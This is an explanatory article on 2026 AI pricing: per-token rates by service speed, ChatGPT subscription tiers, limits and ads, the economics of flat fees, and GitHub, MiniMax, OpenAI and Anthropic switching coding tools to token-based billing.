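Customers pay less per token if they can wait and more if they are in a hurry. The table shows OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra at each speed, and what each would mean for the cost of the help-desk request, which came to 11.92 cents at standard prices.

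| Service | Output, per million tokens | Help-desk request |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 5.96 cents |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 7.15 cents |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 8.34 cents |
| Standard | $40 | 11.92 cents |
| Fast | $80 | 23.84 cents |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 35.76 cents |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 71.52 cents |

A customer with a broken router cannot wait eight hours for help, but the company could use the batch service to sort the day's complaints overnight.

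The discounts make sense because chips are expensive and a provider needs enough of them for its busiest hour, which leaves many idle at other times. The provider can use idle chips for work that can wait, and can collect that work into large groups that share each reading of the parameters. For fast service, the provider usually puts fewer customers in each group or spreads the model over more chips, so each customer's tokens arrive sooner but the chips produce fewer tokens in total.

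Anthropic also charges half price for batch work. Its fast mode costs twice the standard price and delivers output up to 2.5 times as quickly. On an earlier price list, *Claude Model Pricing*, fast mode cost $30 for input and $150 for output, six times the standard rate. For Gemini 3, Google charges 1.8 times the standard price for priority service and half price for batch work. It seems unlikely that delaying work saves all three companies exactly half their costs, so the batch discount is probably as much a convention as a measure of cost.

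All three providers charge 10% more when a customer requires requests to be processed in a particular region. Part of the reason may be that the provider can't send those requests to idle chips elsewhere.

### Models that run all the time

Running a model only when needed saves money because the customer buys fewer tokens. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second continuously would produce about 130 million in 30 days. At standard prices, that output would cost $5,184 on GPT-6.2 Astra, $1,296 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $65 on Luna. The full bill would be higher because the customer would also pay for what the agent reads.

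Some providers also charge for time. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour to host an agent, on top of the cost of its tokens, but doesn't charge for time the agent spends waiting for a person to reply. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for the hour. An agent that ran nonstop for 30 days would incur $57.60 in hourly charges. That is trivial compared with the cost of Astra's or Fable's output, but almost as much as the cost of Haiku's.

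OpenAI's voice model, GPT-Live 1.1, costs 2 cents a minute, or $1.20 an hour, even on standby. Many electricity bills include a similar standing charge, which households pay whether or not they switch anything on.

### Ten million dollars for one proof

The Navier–Stokes proof cost about $10 million in computing, close to the "tens of millions" of dollars that Altman had predicted in March for a single problem. He made the prediction to Stripe co-founder John Collison in the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). According to Huxiu, the project was also meant to test how far many agents could work together.

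OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an unreleased internal system with proving that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where smooth motion breaks down, in finite time. In a passage quoted by Willison, OpenAI says its agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and used approximately 130 billion output tokens. That is an average of roughly 410,000 tokens a second, on chips that OpenAI could otherwise have used to serve customers. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

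OpenAI also ran its agents on other open problems, using about 300 billion output tokens in all. Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Altman's figure of $10 million works out to about $77 per million output tokens, roughly 50% more than Astra's $50. The comparison is rough because his figure presumably includes the cost of the agents' input tokens, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

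Even so, the proof cost so much mainly because it used so many tokens. It cost about 84 million times as much as the help-desk request and used 52 million times as many output tokens. A customer could buy 130 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at the batch rate for $3.25 million, if OpenAI had the capacity to spare. But OpenAI started the project because its internal model was much more capable than earlier ones, so that many Astra tokens might not have produced a proof.

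### Cheaper answers and more expensive flagships

Altman claimed that the same answer to a hard problem became about 1,000 times cheaper between o1 and GPT-5.4. If the interval was 16 months, that implies a fall of about 180-fold a year. This is much faster than the tenfold annual fall he described in July 2025, which would have made the answer only about 22 times cheaper over the same period.

Lower token prices explain little of the figure Altman cites. In March 2026, UsagePricing listed GPT-5.4 at $2.50 for input and $15 for output, one-sixth of o1's input price and one-quarter of its output price. Altman may have meant OpenAI's own costs, which can fall faster than its prices. In Rev's transcript, he mentions the figure while hoping for models that do more with each watt, and he partly credits engineers who improved the chips' software and the data centres.

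For some problems, however, a customer could have seen a 1,000-fold fall in cost. Suppose o1 used 50,000 output tokens on each attempt at a problem and succeeded once in 50 attempts. At $60 per million tokens, each attempt cost $3, and a correct answer cost $150 on average. If GPT-5.4 solved the problem the first time with 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answer cost 15 cents. The lower token price cuts the cost by a factor of four, the shorter reasoning by a factor of five and the better success rate by a factor of 50, for a total of 1,000. On an easier question that o1 usually got right, the success rate would make little difference and the saving would be about twentyfold. Altman did not name the problem, and the saving would be largest for one that o1 could barely solve.

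Independent measurements over shorter periods show costs falling, but more slowly. Artificial Analysis, as quoted by Willison, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5's score on its coding tasks at less than half the cost per task. Anthropic had released Fable 5 about three months earlier. If costs halved every three months, they would fall 16-fold in a year and about 40-fold in 16 months. This is only one pair of models from rival companies, so the difference may partly reflect how each company sets its prices. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra cost almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored only slightly better.

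Token prices for OpenAI's newest flagship, however, rose for most of this period. After the steep drop from o1, output cost $10 per million tokens on GPT-5, $14 on GPT-5.2 and $15 on GPT-5.4. The price then rose to $30 on GPT-5.5 and $50 on GPT-6 Astra, and fell to $40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the latest models also get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so the cost per task should have fallen by more than the 20% price cut. The rise depends on which model counts as the flagship. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for everyday work, costs less per token than GPT-5.4 did.

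Anthropic's prices have moved less steadily. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 and then $25 for Opus 4.5. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* reports that Anthropic kept that rate through Opus 5 in July, so Opus 4.8, its flagship before Fable, also cost $25. In June, Anthropic added Fable 5 above the Opus line at $50. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept that price in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current price as $40. The output price of Anthropic's smallest model fell from $5 for Haiku 4.5 to 50 cents for Haiku 5.5.

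Customers who don't need the newest flagship can save a lot by waiting. Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens when it came out in September. By November, Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million and scored higher on nearly every test where Anthropic compares the two. These are Anthropic's own tests, and each model ran at its highest effort, so the saving on a whole task could be larger or smaller than the 60% drop in price per output token. A customer who always bought OpenAI's top model paid four times as much per output token in November 2026 as in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

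## ChatGPT's free tier and $20 Plus subscription

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* (updated October 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) lists the same price at launch. If Altman meant that every customer would get a token bill, his claim fits ChatGPT worst, because its users rarely see a price per token. But some ChatGPT plans have limits that track usage almost as closely as a bill would.

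### The plans in late 2026

| Plan | Monthly price in the US | Models in ordinary chat | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | In some countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | In some countries |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 Sol, up to high reasoning | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6.2 Sol, up to extra-high reasoning, and GPT-6 Pro | No |

The model names come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-6.2 Sol in late November, so some subscribers had GPT-6 Sol. The Go price comes from TestingCatalog's January report, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go globally as $8 subscription tier*. The model on the two cheapest plans is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI promised them GPT-6 Luna in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) in October, but its help pages in November listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

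Free and Go users can both send unlimited everyday text messages, subject to checks against abuse. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the $8 Go plan adds longer memory and higher limits on images, file uploads and data analysis.

Unlimited text is recent. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still listed a limit of 160 messages every three hours for Plus and Go users, after which they got a smaller model, and a limit for Free users that could change with demand. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the end of text limits for Free and Go on 6 August. OpenAI had cut GPT-5.6 Luna's API prices by 80% a week earlier, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. The timing suggests that text answers from Luna had become so cheap that metering them was no longer worth the annoyance to users.

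Plus subscribers get a larger model, and OpenAI says they may still meet message caps, especially when demand is high.

### Limits that measure use

A Plus subscriber who reaches the limit on reasoning can wait for it to reset or continue with another model. ChatGPT sometimes switches automatically. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it moves people who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro messages to GPT-5.6 with medium reasoning. In September, OpenAI set the daily limit on voice conversations at three hours on Plus and 15 hours on the $100 Pro plan, with no limit on the $200 plan, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

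A cap on messages measures usage only roughly, because a one-line question counts as much as a request to analyse a long report. OpenAI measures usage more precisely for ChatGPT Work, which does longer jobs such as preparing spreadsheets, and for Codex, its coding agent. Plus includes a shared allowance for the two, with a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The table compares the message estimates in OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* with API prices.

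| Model | Estimated messages in five hours on Plus | API price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 | $10 and $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 | $2 and $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 | $0.10 and $0.50 |

Sol's tokens cost 20 times as much as Luna's, and subscribers get 20 to 23 times as many messages with Luna. Astra's tokens cost five times as much as Sol's, but subscribers get only about three times as many messages with Sol. Astra may need fewer tokens to do the same job, or OpenAI may be more generous with it. The ranges are wide because one message can require far more work than another. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that usage depends on the model, the amount of text it processes, reasoning, tools, caching and speed. A token bill depends on the same things, but subscribers see their usage as a percentage of an allowance instead of an amount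 in dollars.

Subscribers who use up their allowance can wait for it to reset, and many can also pay for an immediate reset or buy credits. OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* describes a further allowance that some accounts get on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Failed jobs still use allowance or credits.

OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* lists credit charges by the token. In ChatGPT for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, a million output tokens cost 1,250 credits on GPT-6 Astra and 30 on GPT-5.6 Luna. For all four models on the list, one credit buys exactly 4 cents' worth of tokens at API prices. OpenAI says a typical PowerPoint task uses 10 to 50 credits, or 40 cents to $2 at those prices.

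Economists call this arrangement a three-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee, an included allowance, and a charge for each unit beyond it. Subscribers who stay within the allowance pay only the flat fee, while those who buy credits pay for each further token, as Altman described. The $20 plan can therefore count for or against his prediction, depending on how much a subscriber uses it in a given month.

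### How a flat fee works for the seller

Suppose a provider has 100 subscribers who each pay $20. The costs below are invented, but flat plans typically have a few heavy users.

| Subscribers | Number | Cost of serving each | Total they pay | Total they cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70 | $4 | $1,400 | $280 |
| Moderate | 25 | $16 | $500 | $400 |
| Heavy | 5 | $200 | $100 | $1,000 |
| All | 100 | | $2,000 | $1,680 |

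The provider has $320 left, even though five people account for 60% of its costs, because the light users pay five times what they cost. If the provider limits each subscriber to $100 worth of service, which affects only five of them, its costs fall to $1,180 and it keeps $820.

Without a limit, a few more heavy users can make the plan unprofitable. If five more join, revenue rises by $100 and costs by $1,000, leaving the provider with a $580 loss. An unlimited plan tends to attract heavy users, because they have the most to gain from it, and it encourages everyone else to use more. When AOL, then the largest American internet provider, replaced hourly charges with an unlimited plan at $19.95 in December 1996, so many customers stayed online that others couldn't get through on its phone lines.

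OpenAI had a similar problem with its first Pro plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI considers usage-based pricing for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Altman admitted the company was losing money on the plan at $200 a month. He had chosen the price himself and expected a profit.

OpenAI now sells Pro at three prices, so people who use more pay more, in large steps. It can also change the size of the allowance. In October 2026, it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans, left Plus unchanged, and cancelled a cut to the $200 plan that it had announced a month earlier. Halving an allowance doubles the price per unit for customers who use all of it, even if the advertised price stays the same. The $20 price of Plus has changed much less than what subscribers get for it.

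### How much use $20 covers

Until August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens through the API. At those prices, a ChatGPT exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would have cost 2 cents, half a cent for the input and one and a half cents for the output. Twenty dollars would have bought 1,000 such exchanges, or about 33 a day for a month.

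The table repeats the calculation with the prices that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* listed in late November for large companies that pay by the token. For these models, those prices match the API's standard prices.

| Exchange | Cost | Exchanges for $20 | Per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, old price | 2.00 cents | 1,000 | 33 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.70 cents | 2,857 | 95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, with 2,000 reasoning tokens | 2.70 cents | 741 | 25 |
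| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.80 cents | 714 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.08 cents | 25,000 | 833 |

The two GPT-6.2 Sol rows are the most relevant to Plus. Someone who asks short questions that use no reasoning would have to send 95 a day before Plus became cheaper than paying by the token. With moderate reasoning, 25 a day would be enough. The input also includes ChatGPT's own instructions, remembered details and earlier messages, so 1,000 tokens is a low estimate for most conversations. An exchange with 20,000 uncached input tokens costs 4.5 cents even without reasoning, which lowers the break-even point to 15 a day.

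A Plus subscriber reaches the break-even point much sooner with voice. At OpenAI's API rate of 5 cents a minute, $20 buys six hours and 40 minutes, not counting the cost of any model working behind the voice. A subscriber who talked for the full three hours every day would use $270 worth of voice in a month.

OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these list prices. If answering with GPT-6.2 Sol costs OpenAI half the list price, Plus still becomes cheaper for the subscriber than paying by the token after 2,857 short exchanges a month, but the fee covers OpenAI's chip costs up to 5,714. The fee also has to contribute to training, staff and the free tier, so OpenAI needs many subscribers to stay well below 5,714.

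Under the old cap of 160 messages every three hours, someone who sent the maximum around the clock would have sent 38,400 messages in a month. At 2 cents each, they would have cost $768 at list price. Nobody types that much, so the cap mainly stopped people from sharing accounts or connecting them to automated software. The profit depended on most people sending far fewer messages than the cap allowed.

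### Who pays for the free users

A free user who has ten short exchanges a day with GPT-5.6 Luna costs 24 cents a month at list price. A hundred million such users would cost $24 million a month, and more if they made images or used voice. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT.

Paying subscribers cover part of this. When OpenAI launched Plus, it said subscriptions would help it keep offering free access. If OpenAI has $10 left from each Plus subscriber after the cost of serving them, one subscriber can pay for about 42 of these free users. The free tier also brings in subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* shows that people who reach the image limit see a button to get Plus. OpenAI may also use free users' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out.

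Investors cover the costs that revenue from subscriptions and advertising doesn't. They can accept losses on free users for years if they expect those users to subscribe, see advertisements or stay away from a competitor.

### How the ads work

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company is gradually extending them to Free and Go users in selected regions. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* said ads would help keep ChatGPT available for free and at affordable prices.

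An ad normally appears below an answer, with a label. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, each ad includes the company's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when it finishes. The system chooses ads mainly by their relevance to the conversation, and also by advertisers' bids when several ads are eligible. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad beside the answer.

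If users allow personalisation, OpenAI can also use their past chats, memories and responses to earlier ads. It didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It says that advertisers get totals such as views and clicks but never see conversations, and that ads do not influence answers. It does not show ads to users it identifies as under 18, in temporary chats, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

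Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose access to some tools. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reported the same trade-off when the test began. Free users therefore get more use in exchange for seeing ads, not for money.

Advertising also means that an extra message from a free user can earn OpenAI money, while one from a Plus subscriber brings in no additional revenue. At Luna's list price, 1,000 short exchanges cost 80 cents. If one answer in five carried an ad, OpenAI would need $4 per thousand ad views to cover that cost, which is within the ordinary range for online advertising. The share of answers with ads is a guess, and a conversation about a family illness earns nothing. Still, advertising helps explain why OpenAI could remove text limits for free users.

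Advertisers on ChatGPT pay for attention, and the number of tokens in an answer does not affect the price. A long explanation of algebra may earn nothing, while a two-line answer about mattresses may earn several cents. Advertising is the part of OpenAI's consumer income that is hardest to describe as selling tokens in any sense a customer would recognise.

### Why people choose flat fees

Economists noticed long before ChatGPT that people choose flat fees even when metered service would be cheaper. In *The Demand for Local Telephone Service* (1987), Kenneth Train, Daniel McFadden and Moshe Ben-Akiva studied 434 households in Pennsylvania that could choose from up to five kinds of local phone service, two metered and three with flat fees. People who expect to talk a lot prefer a flat fee, but people with a flat fee also talk more, so the researchers modeled each household's choice of service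 and pattern of calls together. They found that households valued flat-fee service more than metered service even when the same calls would have cost the same under both.

*Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) examined why people choose a flat fee when a metered tariff would cost them less. It compared what an internet provider's customers paid with what they would have paid on its other tariffs, and surveyed customers about their attitudes. Some overestimated how much they would use the service. Some wanted insurance against an unexpectedly large bill. Others enjoyed the service less when they knew that each minute cost money, which researchers call the taxi-meter effect. Customers who paid too much on a flat fee were not significantly more likely to leave the provider, but those who paid too much on a metered tariff were. A provider that moves its customers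 to a meter to protect its margins may therefore lose some of them.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members with a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Many Plus subscribers presumably also pay more than they would if they were charged by use.

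All three reasons should apply to ChatGPT, and the desire for insurance may be stronger because usage is harder to judge. Telephone customers knew how long a call had lasted, but ChatGPT users can't tell beforehand whether a question will take 500 reasoning tokens or 20,000, and most people have no feel for tokens as a unit. The taxi-meter effect came up when Altman suggested in March 2025 that OpenAI might turn the $20 plan into credits. The Decoder reported that many users worried about "credit anxiety", meaning that they would hesitate to ask things for fear of running out.

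The telephone and internet customers chose between flat and metered tariffs from the same company, but OpenAI doesn't offer ordinary consumers a metered version of ChatGPT's chat, and its API is mainly for developers. The popularity of Plus therefore shows that people will accept a flat fee, but not how many would choose it over a metered plan.

### The case for a meter

The strongest argument for metering is that light users would stop paying for heavy ones. If the provider in the example with 100 subscribers still collected $2,000 but charged everyone in proportion to the cost of serving them, the 70 light users would each pay $4.76 instead of $20, the moderate users about $19, and the heavy users $238. Most of the heavy users would then cut back or leave, so the provider would probably collect less than $2,000, but light users could still pay much less than they do now.

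At current prices, the saving could be large. Someone who has five exchanges a day with GPT-6.2 Sol, each using 2,000 reasoning tokens, would pay about $4 a month by the token, compared with $20 for Plus. The free tier weakens the argument, though, because a light user who is content with Luna gets unlimited text for free. The people who lose most from the flat fee are those who want a better model only occasionally.

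Per-token billing also gives users a reason to choose a small model for an easy question, while flat-fee subscribers have little reason to economise until they get close to a limit. A provider that bills by the token makes more money from wordy answers. Under a flat fee, it makes more when subscribers use less, which may tempt it to tighten limits or send questions to a cheaper model. Customers can notice a price rise on a token bill more easily than a slightly worse answer.

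### Altman on subscriptions

Altman chose the $20 price without much research. The Decoder, citing an interview he gave to Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI tested prices of $20 and $42 in late 2022. People thought $42 was too much and seemed happy with $20.

In the same interview, published in January 2025, he said many customers were asking for usage-based pricing. They might need $1,000 worth of computing some months and very little in others. He rejected billing by time as a relic of the AOL era. OpenAI has since adopted time-based billing for voice on the API, where a minute is easier to understand than a count of audio tokens.

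Altman's March 2025 credits proposal would have gone further by letting subscribers spend their $20 on features such as Deep Research, which writes long reports from many sources, and buy more credits when they ran out. Users who disliked the idea suggested keeping the existing plans and selling extra use, or adding a plan at $50 to $70. OpenAI ended up doing something close to both. Subscribers keep an included allowance, many can buy credits once they use it up, and the cheapest Pro plan costs $100. By then the strongest demand for usage-based pricing came from coding, where agents can use as much in an afternoon as a chat user does in months.

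In May 2025, at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Altman said OpenAI wanted to be people's "core AI subscription". OpenAI took a step in that direction in September 2026, when it began letting some Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps. Subscribers set a limit for each app, and the app's usage counts against their allowance. This makes the monthly fee something like a payment for a prepaid supply of model use. These subscribers still aren't billed by the token, but they can buy AI from OpenAI and use it in another company's product, which brings the subscription closer to Altman's comparison with electricity.

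Altman made his prediction about selling tokens between that event and the app preview. Three months later, at Stanford, he returned to the idea of a subscription, now covering all of a person's devices and background agents. Together, his remarks suggest that he expected people to keep signing up for a monthly fee, with some form of metering for heavy users. He has not described such a plan in detail, and a monthly fee is difficult to combine with metering when an agent runs constantly.

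OpenAI faced that difficulty in September, when it introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations. It offered them to some Pro subscribers, did not count their use toward plan allowances for the first month, and said it would announce usage terms afterwards. At GPT-6 Astra's API price, an agent writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would cost about $6,500 over 30 days. Even the $500 plan would cover less than 8% of that, so a flat fee can cover such an agent only if the agent is idle most of the time.

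## The 2026 move from flat plans to metered billing

On 1 June 2026, GitHub in the United States and MiniMax in China, which both sold AI coding tools for a monthly fee, switched from counting customers' requests to counting tokens. OpenAI had started billing some business customers by the token for coding in April, and in December it began measuring ordinary subscribers' allowances in tokens too. Anthropic announced a similar step in May and postponed it in June. All four companies sold plans on which an agent could work for hours after a single instruction.

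### Why agents strained flat plans

A limit on messages works fairly well for chat, because people type slowly and few answers are extremely long. Agents remove both restraints. When someone sends a coding agent one message asking it to fix a program's failing tests, the model may take a hundred steps, reading files, changing code and running the tests, and it processes the whole history again at each step.

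In June, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a quick question with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents. If an agent takes 100 steps, each adding 1,500 tokens of new material and 500 tokens of output, the history grows to 200,000 tokens and the model reprocesses 9.9 million tokens of earlier text along the way. If cached text costs a tenth of the input price, the reprocessing costs $4.95, the new material 75 cents and the output $1.50. A plan that counts messages treats the agent's task the same as the question, even though the task costs $7.20, or 288 times as much.

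Flat plans depend on light users paying more than they cost to serve. Agents make that harder to sustain, because they can work while the subscriber sleeps, and a subscriber can run several at once. A developer at the software company Quesma calculated that one day of agent coding would have cost $283 at token prices, including $110 for a fast mode he had switched on by accident. He does similar work every weekday on a $200 monthly plan. Without the fast mode, 21 such days would cost about $3,600 at token prices.

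That is close to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes. SemiAnalysis assumed that tokens sell for four times what they cost to produce, and found that a subscriber who used a quarter of the limit would cost the provider at least 25% more than the fee. On those assumptions, the full limit is worth 20 times the fee at token prices. The blog calls the fourfold markup implausible, and a smaller markup would mean a larger loss for the provider.

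### GitHub Copilot

Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, used to include a monthly allowance of "premium requests" in its plans. When GitHub introduced these in 2025, the $10 Pro plan came with 300 and the $39 Pro+ plan with 1,500, and extra requests cost 4 cents each. A request to an expensive model counted as several. The length of the work didn't affect the count, so the agent session above could have used $7.20 worth of tokens but counted as one 4-cent request.

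On 27 April, GitHub (2026) announced the end of this system in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*. From 1 June, each plan would include "AI Credits", and Copilot would deduct credits for each job's input, cached and output tokens at the model's published API price. The monthly fees stayed the same.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Credits included | Credits for existing customers, June to August |
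|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $39 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 |

At GPT-5.5's price, the credits on the Pro plan would pay for 400 of the quick questions, or for one agent session and 112 questions. A subscriber who uses all the credits pays as much per token as an API customer, so the fee has become something like a minimum spend. This is the 2026 change to individual plans that comes closest to Altman's picture of people buying intelligence on a meter.

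GitHub passes on API prices, so customers now pay the full price difference between models. The session would cost $6.95 at the price of Claude Opus 4.8 ($5 for input and $25 for output), which saves almost nothing. At OpenAI's current price for its small GPT-6 Luna, it would cost about 14 cents, provided that model could do the job in the same number of steps.

The main reason GitHub gave for the change was cost. It said that a quick question and a multi-hour session could cost the user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the growing expense but this was "no longer sustainable". It added that metering would reduce the need to restrict heavy users. Capacity was evidently a problem, since GitHub had tightened its individual plans a week earlier, and Neowin's *It's official* (2026) links a pause in new sign-ups to a surge in use. The pause was still in effect when the new billing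 began.

Heavy users faced a price rise even though GitHub kept its fees unchanged. Under the old system, subscribers who ran out of premium requests could carry on with a cheaper model. GitHub abolished that fallback, so they now have to stop, buy more credits or move to a bigger plan. People with annual plans stayed on premium requests until their plans ran out, but GitHub raised the multipliers for them on 1 June. GitHub left code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, outside the credit system.

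Companies got some help with the transition. They can pool credits, so a few developers with heavy use can draw on what their colleagues leave unused. A firm with 100 Enterprise users had $7,000 of credits a month until August and $3,900 from September, a 44% drop that may have come as a second shock. In its June notice, GitHub also introduced budgets for individual users that cover all their use, including the part within the allowance. It reserved the right to limit how much extra an individual subscriber could buy, depending on billing history and past use.

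Developers' reactions ranged from understanding to frustration, according to *GitHub Copilot Moving to Usage-Based Billing on June 1, 2026*, a short summary on a personal site (abhay-byte, 2026). Much of the debate was about predictability. A premium request had a known price before the work began, but under usage-based billing, a developer who starts an agent doesn't know whether it will need 20 steps or 200. GitHub offered a preview of the new bills in May, which would have helped mainly people whose work varied little.

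### MiniMax on the same day

MiniMax changed its billing when it released a new model, M3. Its subscription for programmers had allowed a fixed number of calls to the model every five hours and, unusually for China, had no weekly limit. DoNews' *MiniMax“变相涨价”，用户究竟在不满什么？* (2026) reports that the company switched to counting tokens and added a weekly limit without telling subscribers beforehand. One subscriber said his plan used to cover about 1,500 calls in five hours and now covered 300 to 500. Another, who regularly had the model read very large codebases, complained that the same jobs used up his allowance far faster. Users demanded refunds on a public complaints site.

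The company apologised that evening for failing to explain the change. It lifted the weekly limit for people who had subscribed before 22 March, permanently raised the weekly M3 allowance by 50% for those who had subscribed from then until 5 June, and doubled everyone's five-hour allowance for the first week. It continued to count tokens, and newer customers were the least satisfied because they still had a weekly limit.

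MiniMax's *Token Plan Migration Guide* promises existing subscribers that they can use the previous model, M2.7, at least as much as before, and says that the $20 plan allows 8% more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints, which were largely about M3 and long inputs. The old plans counted calls, so subscribers could send a million tokens for the same price as a thousand. People who make many short calls may well have gained from the change, and they had no reason to visit a complaints site.

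MiniMax's plans are still flat and very cheap for people who use them fully. The $120 plan covers roughly 12.5 billion tokens a month, or just under a cent per million, which is less than OpenAI charges for cached text on Luna. Subscribers who exceed the allowance can use credits at MiniMax's API prices.

DoNews traces MiniMax's switch to the company's finances. MiniMax took in $79 million in 2025, 159% more than the year before, and made an adjusted loss of about $251 million. Its gross margin was about 70% on services for businesses and 4.7% on consumer products. Counting tokens ties each customer's usage limit to the company's costs, which makes it easier to avoid losing money on any one subscriber.

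### OpenAI's changes to Codex

In *Beyond rate limits*, OpenAI argues that customers who reach a usage limit have to come back later, while paying from the first token discourages them from experimenting. To avoid both problems, it chose an allowance for its coding agent, Codex, with credits for use beyond it.

OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) introduced Codex-only seats for business customers on 2 April, with no fixed fee, no rate limits and charges based entirely on token use. On 24 June, OpenAI stopped offering new Codex-only seats on its Business plan, though existing ones continued. On a later rate card, OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, but warns that it varies widely.

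The same rate card sets a fixed price for chat. A business customer on credits pays 10 credits for a message to GPT-6 Sol, however much the model reasons. At 4 cents a credit, that is 40 cents, the price of 40,000 of the model's output tokens. OpenAI used to price Codex by the message too, and still does for a few large customers. It now charges nearly all customers on credits for the tokens Codex uses, because coding tasks vary so much in length.

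Individual subscribers mostly noticed changes in their usage limits. For several weeks in the summer, they had only a weekly limit on Codex and on Work, ChatGPT's agent for office tasks. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that OpenAI brought back the five-hour limit for Plus on 25 August to manage its computing resources.

OpenAI announced the larger change in November. *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* said that from December, Plus, Pro and Business plans would each have a single token allowance covering both ChatGPT and Codex. Everyday "Instant" chat doesn't count towards it. Keverenge (2026) explains in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that subscribers who had used up their Codex allowance could previously still take hard questions to ChatGPT's reasoning models. Now, coding leaves them with less of the allowance for research reports. OpenAI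 said that most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than before, but it didn't publish the size of the new allowance. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* takes its headline from one subscriber's reaction.

*OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) quotes a 25 November email in which OpenAI said that some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had "used less of your allowance than intended". It had corrected the count, so subscribers might reach their limits sooner at the same price. The email gave no figures, but TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported on 1 December that the allowance could run out up to 40% faster. If that means up to 1.4 times the old rate, an affected subscriber gets up to 29% less work for the same fee.

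The subscriber in that headline would have exhausted a five-hour allowance in 28 minutes. He may have given an expensive model an unusually large job, and complaints on Reddit are a poor guide to the average user's experience. The demand for more openness is still reasonable, because a percentage of an allowance means little to a subscriber who doesn't know how large the allowance is.

### Anthropic's postponed plan

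Anthropic tried to bill automated use of Claude separately from use by people. Its Agent SDK is a toolkit for building agents on Claude, and the command "claude -p" lets a script run Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Both drew on the same subscription limits as ordinary conversation. In May, Anthropic announced that from 15 June they would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, spent at full API prices. An employee told subscribers that they wouldn't pay extra. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* called this incomplete, because the subscription limits were heavily subsidised and the credit was not.

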